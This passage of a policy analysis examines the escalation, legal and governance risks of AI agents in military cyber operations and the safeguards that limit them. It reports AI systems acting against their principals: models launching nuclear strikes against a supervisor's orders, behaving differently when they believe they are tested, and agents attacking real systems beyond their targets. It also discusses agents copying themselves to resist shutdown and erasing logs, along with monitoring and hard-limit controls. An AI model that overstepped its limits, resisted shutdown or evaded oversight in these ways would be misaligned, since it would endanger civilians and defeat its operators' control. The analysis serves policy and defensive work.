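Researchers have studied escalation mostly by asking language models to play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had five models run fictional nations, with actions that ranged from trade agreements to cyber attacks and nuclear strikes. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also cites similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

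In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 crisis games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each of the 329 turns, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. The 95% in King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats and alerts by both sides, not to nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

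Payne's games also included accidents like those in the two-defender loop. The software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Some models treated their own accidents as a chance to look dangerously unpredictable. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level from a lower, though already extreme, one.

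GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other features of those scenarios. Even so, an agent that seems restrained in an exercise without a deadline may behave differently in a crisis.

Models chose nuclear weapons much less often when they answered single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from counting answers instead of games. A player with a 2% chance of nuclear use at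 each of 20 independent decisions would use nuclear weapons in about a third of games. That is still well below Payne's rates, so a long contest with a rival probably also makes nuclear use more likely.

When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

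The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answer as much as the facts of the crisis. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues note that some of them recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

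Models therefore do not always behave better when they treat a situation as a test. Their behaviour seems to depend on which kind of test they take it to be. The models in Chupilkin's study became more cautious when told that the test concerned human values, whereas Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it had concluded that it was in a hacking exercise.

All these games are much simpler than a real crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract simulations give limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, notes that a language model sometimes also referees the game, deciding what each action leads to, so the referee may cause the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and conclude that nobody yet knows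 what causes the escalation.

Few of the studies compare models with people, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared them with 107 national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, according to Jensen and colleagues, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. The experiments together are good evidence that language models give unstable advice about war, but they are weak evidence about how often a real agent would escalate and provide very little evidence about an agent whose only job is to defend a network.

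### Why cyber operations have rarely led to force

Governments have attacked one another's computers for decades, but Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan conclude in their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that this has rarely led to serious escalation. About 60% of the incidents in one dataset of publicly attributed state operations were espionage, which governments usually tolerate to some degree. No country treated even the NotPetya attack as a reason for war. In 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza where it said Hamas hackers worked, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

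This is stronger evidence than the war games because it comes from governments that faced real losses. But it mostly covers operations that people controlled. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* attributes the restraint partly to human operators, who calibrated their attacks and could pause or abort them. Governments also had time to think. The United States and Britain took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya.

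*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that a peaceful outcome in a proxy war does not prove that the pressure to escalate was low, because strong efforts to calm the situation may have offset it. The same is true of cyber conflict. Its record of staying contained should be a fairly good guide to how learning systems will affect it if the reason is that cyber damage is usually reversible and rarely kills anyone, but a weaker guide to agents that respond before people can choose to hold back if such choices are what kept it contained. Both explanations are probably partly right. Keeping people in charge of counterattacks would preserve the conditions under which the good record arose.

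### The warning about highly autonomous agents

The most detailed recent warning is *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It describes agents that could run a whole attack campaign without supervision, at the level of about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. The Institute does not expect such agents to make governments choose war more often, but it worries about two less likely outcomes: an accidental nuclear crisis and an agent that its operators can no longer stop.

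The Institute suggests that these agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It starts from a measurement by METR, the evaluation organisation, that in December 2025 the best model could complete software tasks that take a person 6 hours and 34 minutes, with a 50% success rate. This task length had been doubling about every seven months. Reaching a month of work, or about 192 hours, would take

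log₂(192 / 6.57) ≈ 4.9 doublings

or about 34 months, which leads to late 2028. A similar calculation from AISI's hacking tests, which started at 1 hour and 20 minutes and doubled every eight months, leads to 2030.

The result depends on how reliable the agent has to be. At an 80% success rate, the same model could complete only 55-minute tasks. If that length also doubled every seven months, it would reach a month in mid-2030, about a year and a half later. Attackers who can easily retry don't need an 80% success rate, but one failure can expose an operation against a well-defended military network.

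The evidence about AI's hacking ability has changed quickly. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, but developers have since released much stronger models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that the simpler tests are now too easy for AI agents and that researchers need to test them against active defenders. Until researchers do, it will be hard to tell how close an agent is to the level the Institute describes.

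In its argument about nuclear war, the Institute assumes that cheaper attacks will mean more attacks on military systems. Some of these systems share equipment with the systems that control nuclear weapons, so an agent sent to disrupt ordinary communications might also disrupt nuclear ones, and the victim might fear a first strike was coming. If attacks became ten times as common and each remained equally risky, such accidents would also become about ten times as common. The number of operators may grow as well. According to Just Security, a US memo on cyber operations by private companies for the government does not exclude AI agents.

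This path seems possible but unlikely. Senior US commanders have judged the cyber threat to today's nuclear control systems "fairly minimal", largely because the equipment is old and poorly connected, though modernisation will connect more of it. The often-cited limit of about 25 minutes for a decision is the flight time of a Russian missile, so a government that finds an intruder in its warning network but sees no missiles has longer to investigate. The danger is greatest when an intrusion coincides with a false alarm or an existing crisis. Governments are also most likely to loosen their control over agents at such times.

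The argument about losing control depends on more assumptions. An agent would have to keep copies of itself running, pay for or steal computing power, and resist its operators' attempts to shut it down. The Institute itself thinks early versions would probably fail at this. Stuxnet could hide on an ordinary office computer, but the most capable language models need expensive specialised chips, which are harder to steal unnoticed. If an agent relies on a model running on its operator's servers, the operator can switch that model off.

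Smaller models weaken this protection. An agent like ECHOTRIBBLE's, which has to work on systems with no outside connection, would need to carry its own model. That would probably make it less capable, but its operators could not stop it by switching off a server.

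## What do law and government policy require?

No treaty or statute appears to deal specifically with learning systems in military cyber operations. Commanders have to apply the general laws of war, along with national policies written mostly for missiles, drones or ordinary software. Some of those policies do not cover cyberspace, and few set out what should happen when a system changes after approval.

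The table compares the main instruments. Some bind only as internal orders, which officials must follow but outsiders usually can't enforce in court.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Does it reach military cyber operations? | Does it address learning after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | Yes, its parties | Yes, in armed conflict, though lawyers dispute how far | Not explicitly |
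| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2023 text) | Yes, the Pentagon | No | Yes, but only for the weapons it covers |
| US Instruction 3600.03 on testing cyber tools (2026) | Yes, the Pentagon | Only tools for attack and intrusion | Partly |
| US memorandum NSPM-11 on national security AI (2026) | Yes, federal agencies | Yes | Mainly changes by suppliers |
| US cyber strategy (March 2026) | No | Yes | No |
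| US memorandum on private cyber operations (August 2026) | Yes, agencies and the companies they authorise | Yes | Apparently not |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly, through security rules |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | No | Yes, for high-risk civilian systems |
| UK defence rules on dependable AI (2024) | Yes, the Ministry of Defence | Apparently | Partly |
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | No | Probably | Yes |
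| Paris Call (2026) | No | Unclear | Apparently not |

### An agent disables a hospital by mistake

The law of armed conflict limits how the sides in a war may fight. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm. Additional Protocol I sets out all three rules. The United States has never ratified it, but accepts the basic principles as binding on every country.

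Suppose country A is at war with country B and sends an agent to disable a server that schedules B's ammunition deliveries. The agent misidentifies a server with a similar name as the target and wipes its operating system. The server belongs to a civilian hospital. For twelve hours, doctors can't open patient records and ambulances have to go elsewhere, until technicians reinstall the software from a backup. Nobody dies and no equipment breaks.

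Lawyers would disagree about whether this was an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which traditionally means acts likely to injure people or damage objects. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) explains that cyber operations fit this definition badly because they mostly affect data and rarely break anything physical.

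The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by an international group of legal experts, records several views on when a loss of function counts as damage. Some experts thought it counts only if restoring function requires replacing physical parts, so the hospital's loss would not qualify. Others included cases that require reinstalling the operating system, so it would qualify. Still others counted any loss of function. Governments also disagree. Israel said in 2020 that an attack requires physical damage, whereas France counts an operation as an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily.

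If a cyber operation counts as an attack, the party conducting it must follow detailed rules on choosing and checking targets. If it doesn't, the party must still take "constant care" to spare civilians, but lawyers disagree about what else it owes them. The Lieber Institute article describes two hypothetical allies that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. One ally treats the operation as an attack and the other doesn't, so only one believes it must verify its targets. Because fewer rules clearly apply to operations that aren't attacks, governments have a reason to design operations that stay just below that threshold.

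But hospitals have extra protection. The parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical facilities at all times, and the Tallinn Manual extends this to the computers and data that hospitals need. So A couldn't escape responsibility just by arguing that it hadn't carried out an attack. Banks in the same position would have a much weaker claim.

A could also argue that it made an honest mistake. Lawyers usually judge a commander's decision by what the commander reasonably believed from the information available at the time. With an agent, they would have to examine what the people who launched it knew about its reliability. If A had tested the agent on hundreds of networks containing civilian lookalikes and found almost no errors, its mistake might seem reasonable. But Claude Opus 4.7 has already attacked a real company whose name resembled its target's, and Anthropic has published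 the details. It would therefore be hard to call the hospital error unforeseeable.

Lawyers also disagree about how soon before an attack a person has to check the target. Some think A's commanders can take adequate precautions in advance by giving the agent a list of approved machines and a time limit. Others think a person has to assess the actual target before the agent damages it. The Lieber Institute article notes that people usually take part in planning, but have less oversight once the software starts selecting targets. If A's agent could have asked a person for confirmation but didn't, A would have to explain why asking wasn't feasible. The risk of detection might be a good reason in some operations but not in others.

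Proportionality matters less in this version of the case, because A expected to hit a military server and harm no civilians. It would matter a great deal if the ammunition server also held the hospital's records, because A would then have to weigh the military advantage against the harm to patients. That is difficult to do if nobody knows in advance which server the agent will choose.

Judging each target separately can also hide the overall risk. Suppose an agent may attack 300 servers, and each has an independent 1% chance of supporting a hospital. Each attack looks fairly safe, but attacking all 300 would affect three hospitals on average, with about a 95% chance of affecting at least one.

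The Lieber Institute article argues that AI causes fewer of these problems than people assume, and that much of the uncertainty comes from vague law or features of cyberspace such as shared infrastructure. This argument seems right about the definition of an attack, since a human hacker who wiped the same server would raise the same question. It is less convincing about precautions, because a human hacker can stop and reconsider, and a commander can later ask that person what happened.

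### Who answers for harm that nobody intended?

Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001. Its text is not a treaty, but courts treat much of it as customary law. A government is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The actions of a software agent that an army operates are part of the army's conduct, so the government can't avoid responsibility by saying that the software selected a hospital as a target by itself.

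A private company's conduct can also count as the government's if the company acts on its instructions or under its control. Hiring a contractor to run the agent would therefore probably not protect A from responsibility.

It is harder to say whether A breached an obligation. International law has no general requirement that a government intend the harm, so the answer depends on the particular rule. Some lawyers would say that A breached its duty to respect the hospital as soon as its agent disabled the server. Others would require at least negligence, such as ignoring a known fault in the agent.

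The answer may be different in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict doesn't apply. It is reasonable to assume that most offensive cyber operations happen in peacetime, according to the Lieber Institute article. France and Germany hold that a cyber operation can violate another country's sovereignty, and this rule might cover the hospital even without a war. The UK has said since 2018 that it sees no such specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention in another country's affairs. That ban covers only coercion, so an accidental effect is unlikely to violate it.

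Past mistakes suggest that governments often settle such cases without resolving the legal questions. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building. The United States called this a mistake and agreed to pay $28 million for the damage, plus $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military found that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed war crimes, because they hadn't intended to hit a hospital.

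The Kunduz case shows that an accident can be a breach by the state without making any individual a war criminal. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander who launched an agent despite clear test evidence that it confused hospitals with military sites would be in a worse legal position than one who had no such warning.

B's claim would also depend on evidence that A's agent wiped the server. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) concludes that governments remain responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, but that autonomous agents could make responsibility much harder to prove. If the agent had deleted itself, as ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to, B might never trace the damage to A. A might also lose the records it needed to show that it had taken precautions.

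### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are party to the protocol to decide, while they develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure, and governments don't have to publish their reviews. The United States conducts legal reviews under its own policies, and a 2011 Air Force instruction covered cyber capabilities as well as weapons.

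The Tallinn Manual concludes that governments must also review the legality of cyber means of warfare. A defensive agent that only isolates its owner's machines probably isn't a weapon, so it wouldn't need this review. If the owner later lets it break into attackers' servers, it might become a weapon without any change to its code, and a lawyer who reviewed only software updates would miss this.

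The Lieber Institute article discusses whether Article 36 reviews are adequate for adaptive systems, which may behave differently after the review. An army that retrains its agent every week may be using a new version before its lawyers finish reviewing the old one, a problem testers also face. If the agent stores notes after every task, there may be no distinct new version to review.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises governments to review a weapon again after a modification that changes its function. A new warhead clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a small change to a model's weights does, since its effect on behaviour may be unknown until someone tests it. Reviewing every change would be slow, but letting engineers decide which changes matter would give them part of a legal decision.

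Lawyers also disagree about how predictable a system has to be to pass a legal review. A review traditionally considers a weapon's normal use, not every possible misuse. An army could argue that an agent's rare mistakes don't make it illegal, just as an occasional faulty missile doesn't make missiles illegal. A critic could reply that nobody knows what normal use of a learning system will look like in six months.

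Lawyers could avoid this by reviewing the limits that ordinary code puts on the agent, since these still hold after the agent has learned. They could also approve certain changes in advance, much as the FDA does for some medical devices. Either approach would still require a new review when the army changed the limits.

### What the Pentagon's own rules cover

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and senior review of some weapons. But the Department of Defense's 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Congressional Research Service described the same exclusion in March 2026. An agent that chose and disabled enemy servers by itself would therefore need no approval under the directive.

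The directive's definitions still help in judging official claims about human control. As the Congressional Research Service explains them, a weapon has a human "in the loop" only if a person selects its targets, so daily check-ins alone would not be enough.

The exclusion could change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, or whether a new version would cover cyber tools.

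CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Regular revision makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives officials a yearly chance to loosen the rules. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what would offset any cut in testing or human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions because people routinely confuse different kinds of autonomous weapon.

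The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), or Instruction 3600.03, covers some of the tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The instruction took effect on 15 July. It applies to tools that the armed forces use to attack or break into other people's systems, and explicitly includes those that make decisions through machine learning.

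Testers have to consider a tool's reliability, the collateral damage it might do, and how easily an enemy could take it over. They must also document the conditions in which it would fail. Before finalising the test plan, they have to assess whether the tool could affect critical infrastructure, including the systems that control nuclear weapons. If the armed forces follow these rules, an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE's should get much more scrutiny than Directive 3000.09 would require.

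Under the instruction, developers must also report updates and other changes after approval, including changes in the target's environment, and should recommend whether to test again. Each service sets its own guidance on when a change requires a retest. Evaluators must also keep assessing tools in use, with data from real operations.

This comes closer than Directive 3000.09 to covering an adaptive cyber agent, but it's unclear whether the agent's own learning counts as a modification. A retrained model almost certainly would. A note that an agent writes to itself is a harder case, although the phrase "other changes" is broad and might cover it. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to build a new version of themselves for each device and then report as little as possible, so the developers couldn't easily report each new version and the evaluators would have little operational data.

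Commanders can waive some, but not all, of the tests in an emergency. For operations under Cyber Command's authority, its commander decides whether to grant the waiver, and the applicant may request an indefinite one. The responsible service must still complete the waived tests and report any unintended consequences. This seems a reasonable compromise for an urgent operation, but an agent could do a lot of damage before the service finishes the tests.

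Other exceptions leave larger gaps. Existing approvals remain valid, and the instruction doesn't apply to the NSA's testing of tools for electronic spying. It also excludes unmodified public software. An army might argue that this exception covers a language model it downloaded and left unchanged, but the software that turns the model into an attack agent would be harder to exclude.

Purely defensive agents, such as those in Project Griffin, appear to fall outside both this instruction and Directive 3000.09, though general Pentagon rules on software and network security still apply. But a defensive agent can also shut down an important server, so whether an agent is built for attack or defence is a poor guide to how much damage a mistake could do.

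NSPM-11 is broader and covers AI in both defence and intelligence agencies. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which the White House defines as including the ability to monitor and correct them. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing national security AI. But its main purpose is to speed up adoption, and it gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

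### Strategy, private operators and Congress

The US cyber strategy of March 2026 pledges to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI". It sets priorities but creates no legal duty, so it doesn't settle which agents may act alone or who must test them.

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that the August 2026 memorandum on private cyber operations creates a federally controlled programme in which companies can spy on or disrupt foreign cybercrime groups. The companies may not carry out operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or that would probably count as a use of force under international law.

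These limits depend on what the planners expect to happen. An operation that seemed safe could break the hospital's server if the agent behaved unexpectedly. The government would probably be responsible under international law, because the company had acted under the government's control. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, although implementing guidance could add restrictions.

It also sets a low bar for choosing targets. A criminal group qualifies unless it is part of a foreign government or operates wholly under its direction. If American intelligence agencies can't clearly show a connection to a government, officials are to assume that there isn't one. A group that takes only some of its orders from a foreign government could therefore be a lawful target under the programme, even though that government might regard an operation against the group as an attack on itself.

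Congress has added some binding duties through its yearly defence authorisation acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that one title of the act for the 2026 financial year covers cyber operations, cybersecurity and AI. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes two especially relevant sections. One gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy covering the whole life of an AI system. The other requires security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys, including protection against tampering and data theft.

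These sections should help against poisoning and some other attacks on learning systems, but they apply less directly to an agent that misbehaves when nobody has tampered with it. The act also provides for a framework to assess AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If the waiver policy uses Directive 3000.09's definitions, it won't apply to cyber tools.

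The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 dealt more directly with unintended behaviour. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous systems, and that the armed forces record how those systems select targets. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually provide the evidence missing from the Army's statement that none of its agents has strayed.

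The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work against adaptive adversaries. At the same time, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough money to do this testing.

The House's priorities were somewhat different. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two chambers' versions. The text is not binding until it becomes law, and it is unclear whether it keeps the Senate's rules on unintended behaviour or whether those rules would apply to cyber tools.

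### Europe's rules stop at the military

The EU AI Act applies to companies and public bodies but excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same defensive agent can therefore fall under the Act when a health ministry runs it, but not when an army uses it only for defence.

The Act is unusual in dealing explicitly with systems that keep learning. If the provider of a high-risk system describes planned changes in its original assessment, those changes don't require a new one. The provider must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects what it learns next. Armed forces could use both ideas, but the Act doesn't require them to.

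These duties may not apply even to civilian cyber defence. Under the Act, some AI that protects the safe operation of critical infrastructure is high-risk, but the Act's explanatory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count. The duties for high-risk systems have also not taken effect yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

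Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind many agents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The rules still apply to a provider's civilian products if it also sells to an army.

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Bloomberg reported on 4 December. The investigations would concern tests in which the companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web. If the Commission disagrees and forces the companies to change how they test or train their models, armed forces that use those models might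 benefit too.

Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for Carnegie Europe, think Europe relies too heavily on developers and on checks before a product goes on sale. An agent can pass a security assessment and behave less safely a month later because it has new tools, works in a different environment or has absorbed harmful instructions across many sessions. They want organisations that use agents to monitor them, log their actions and suspend them if their behaviour changes.

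The criticism of one-off certification is sound, but even an amendment to the AI Act that fixed the problem wouldn't cover military systems, because national security remains the responsibility of each EU member state. European armies would have to adopt similar rules themselves.

European agencies that use US models depend on decisions made in Washington. In mid-2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Csernatoni and Pawlak say this effectively disabled the models for all customers. A European agency whose defences relied on one of those models would have had to replace it at short notice, perhaps with a model it hadn't tested.

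In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published an AI policy specifically for the armed forces, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). It binds the ministry internally but is not a statute. It covers AI across defence, which appears to include cyber operations, and requires staff to manage risks throughout a system's life. This gives the ministry a basis for reassessing an agent after an update, although outsiders can't easily tell how strictly it does so. The UK must also review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, to which it is a party.

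### What a supplier can forbid

An AI company can use its contract to limit what a government does with its model. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that in February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Claude and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal targeting without human oversight. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI had a military contract within hours.

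American courts have since reached different conclusions in two cases. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and buy another model, but it couldn't use the dispute to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

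Anthropic's other case, which Fortune's *Judge* (2026) described as narrower, was then before the federal appeals court in Washington. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its options. This is the latest known ruling, so the label stands at least under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law that the Washington court considered.

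Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that the court's broad reading of that law could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the public might hear less about uses that suppliers consider unsafe.

NSPM-11 further limits suppliers' power by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

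The government has good reason to want this control, because a supplier that could switch off a defensive agent during a war would have great power over the outcome, and an unannounced update could make the Pentagon's test results out of date. But a supplier might also discover that its model behaves dangerously, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. It could still warn the agency, but it couldn't withdraw the model on its own. The agency would have to decide, possibly in the middle of an operation, whether the fault was worse than losing the system.

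Supplier terms were never a complete safeguard for cyber operations. Neither of Anthropic's two limits prohibited cyber attacks, and its engineers were reportedly helping the NSA adapt Mythos for offensive use. Governments can also choose among suppliers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to provide AI for classified systems, according to Just Security. If an army runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the developer has no practical way to see how the army uses it or what the model learns.

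### Declarations and talks between governments

In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on voluntary norms for how governments should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly later endorsed them. One norm says that governments should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. It clearly applies to cyber operations, but it covers only intentional damage, so it excludes the hospital accident. The norms also predate today's learning agents and don't mention systems that change after approval. In July 2025 governments agreed to set up a permanent UN forum on cyber security, which could take up these questions.

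In separate UN talks in Geneva, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate to report to a review conference in 2026. The talks have concentrated on weapons that apply physical force, so a treaty based on them might have the same gap as Directive 3000.09.

The United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It says that governments should make sure, for example through monitoring, that the safety features of systems that learn or update continuously have not become worse. That is almost exactly the duty needed for adaptive cyber agents. The declaration covers military AI in general and doesn't exclude cyber operations, but a government that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

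On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Faster alerts could have helped the organisations that waited months to learn about the break-ins of 2026. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China didn't sign, and it is unclear whether the signatories would share an alert about a classified military system.

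Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The call is not binding, and governments would still have to decide whether the framework covers military cyber operations and systems that keep learning. A year would also be very fast, given that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014.

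## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

The fullest official advice on controlling agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the NSA, wrote it together. It tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Project Griffin's agents are meant to change firewalls on the Army's network, which is hard to call low-risk, so the Army already plans to use agents for riskier tasks than this advice recommends.

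### Limiting the damage

Engineers who freeze an agent between updates can release each update in stages. Suppose a new version has a flaw that makes it isolate 5% of healthy workstations. Installing it on all 2,000 of an organisation's workstations at once would disconnect 100 people, while a trial on 100 workstations would disconnect about five. If the new version only recommends actions at first, analysts may spot the flaw before anyone is disconnected.

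If an update goes wrong, engineers can roll back to an earlier version. They have to restore the agent's stored notes as well as its weights, or the old version will read notes written by the faulty one. They also have to know when the trouble began, because if an intruder has spent a month shifting what a detector treats as normal, last week's version is corrupted too. An older version also won't have been trained on the newest malware.

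Hard limits are checks in ordinary code between the agent and the network. The code blocks any action the agent proposes unless both the action and its target are on an approved list. This works whether the bad proposal came from a badly chosen reward, an unfamiliar network or an instruction planted in a log. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for US military software teams, recommends defining what each agent may do before it does anything. Otherwise the agent can do whatever its software allows by default.

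The code should check permissions for every action. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks them only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a permission that no longer applies. The list should also identify machines by something harder to confuse than a name, such as a cryptographic key, because a similar name misled Claude Opus 4.7.

Even a perfect list of permitted actions can't prevent harm from those actions, such as isolating the wrong server. A cap on the number of machines the agent can isolate per hour would keep one misjudgment from shutting down the whole network, but it would also slow the agent's response to a fast-moving worm.

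Another safeguard is to let agents take only reversible actions on their own. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for agents in security operations centres, allows these actions once a second program has checked the evidence, and leaves irreversible changes to a person. The check took only about 1% of the response time. But few actions are completely reversible. Isolating a workstation interrupts work and may alert the intruder, and wiping a machine can destroy evidence.

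Because reviewers are scarce and sometimes approve bad advice, it makes sense to require human approval only for actions with serious effects, such as cutting off a server that hundreds of people use. The Australian-led guidance says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that classified its own actions could label a serious one as routine, perhaps because an intruder had fooled it.

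Logs help people discover a harmful action and work out what happened, though they don't prevent it. In one of the guidance's examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The remedy is to send records to a separate system where the agent can't change them, and to hold any request to delete them until a person approves it. Each record can also include a short code computed from the previous one, which makes later alterations easy to detect. These measures can't reveal an action that was never logged, and according to the guidance, an agent's tools may operate outside the monitored system.

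### Stopping an agent that nobody can reach

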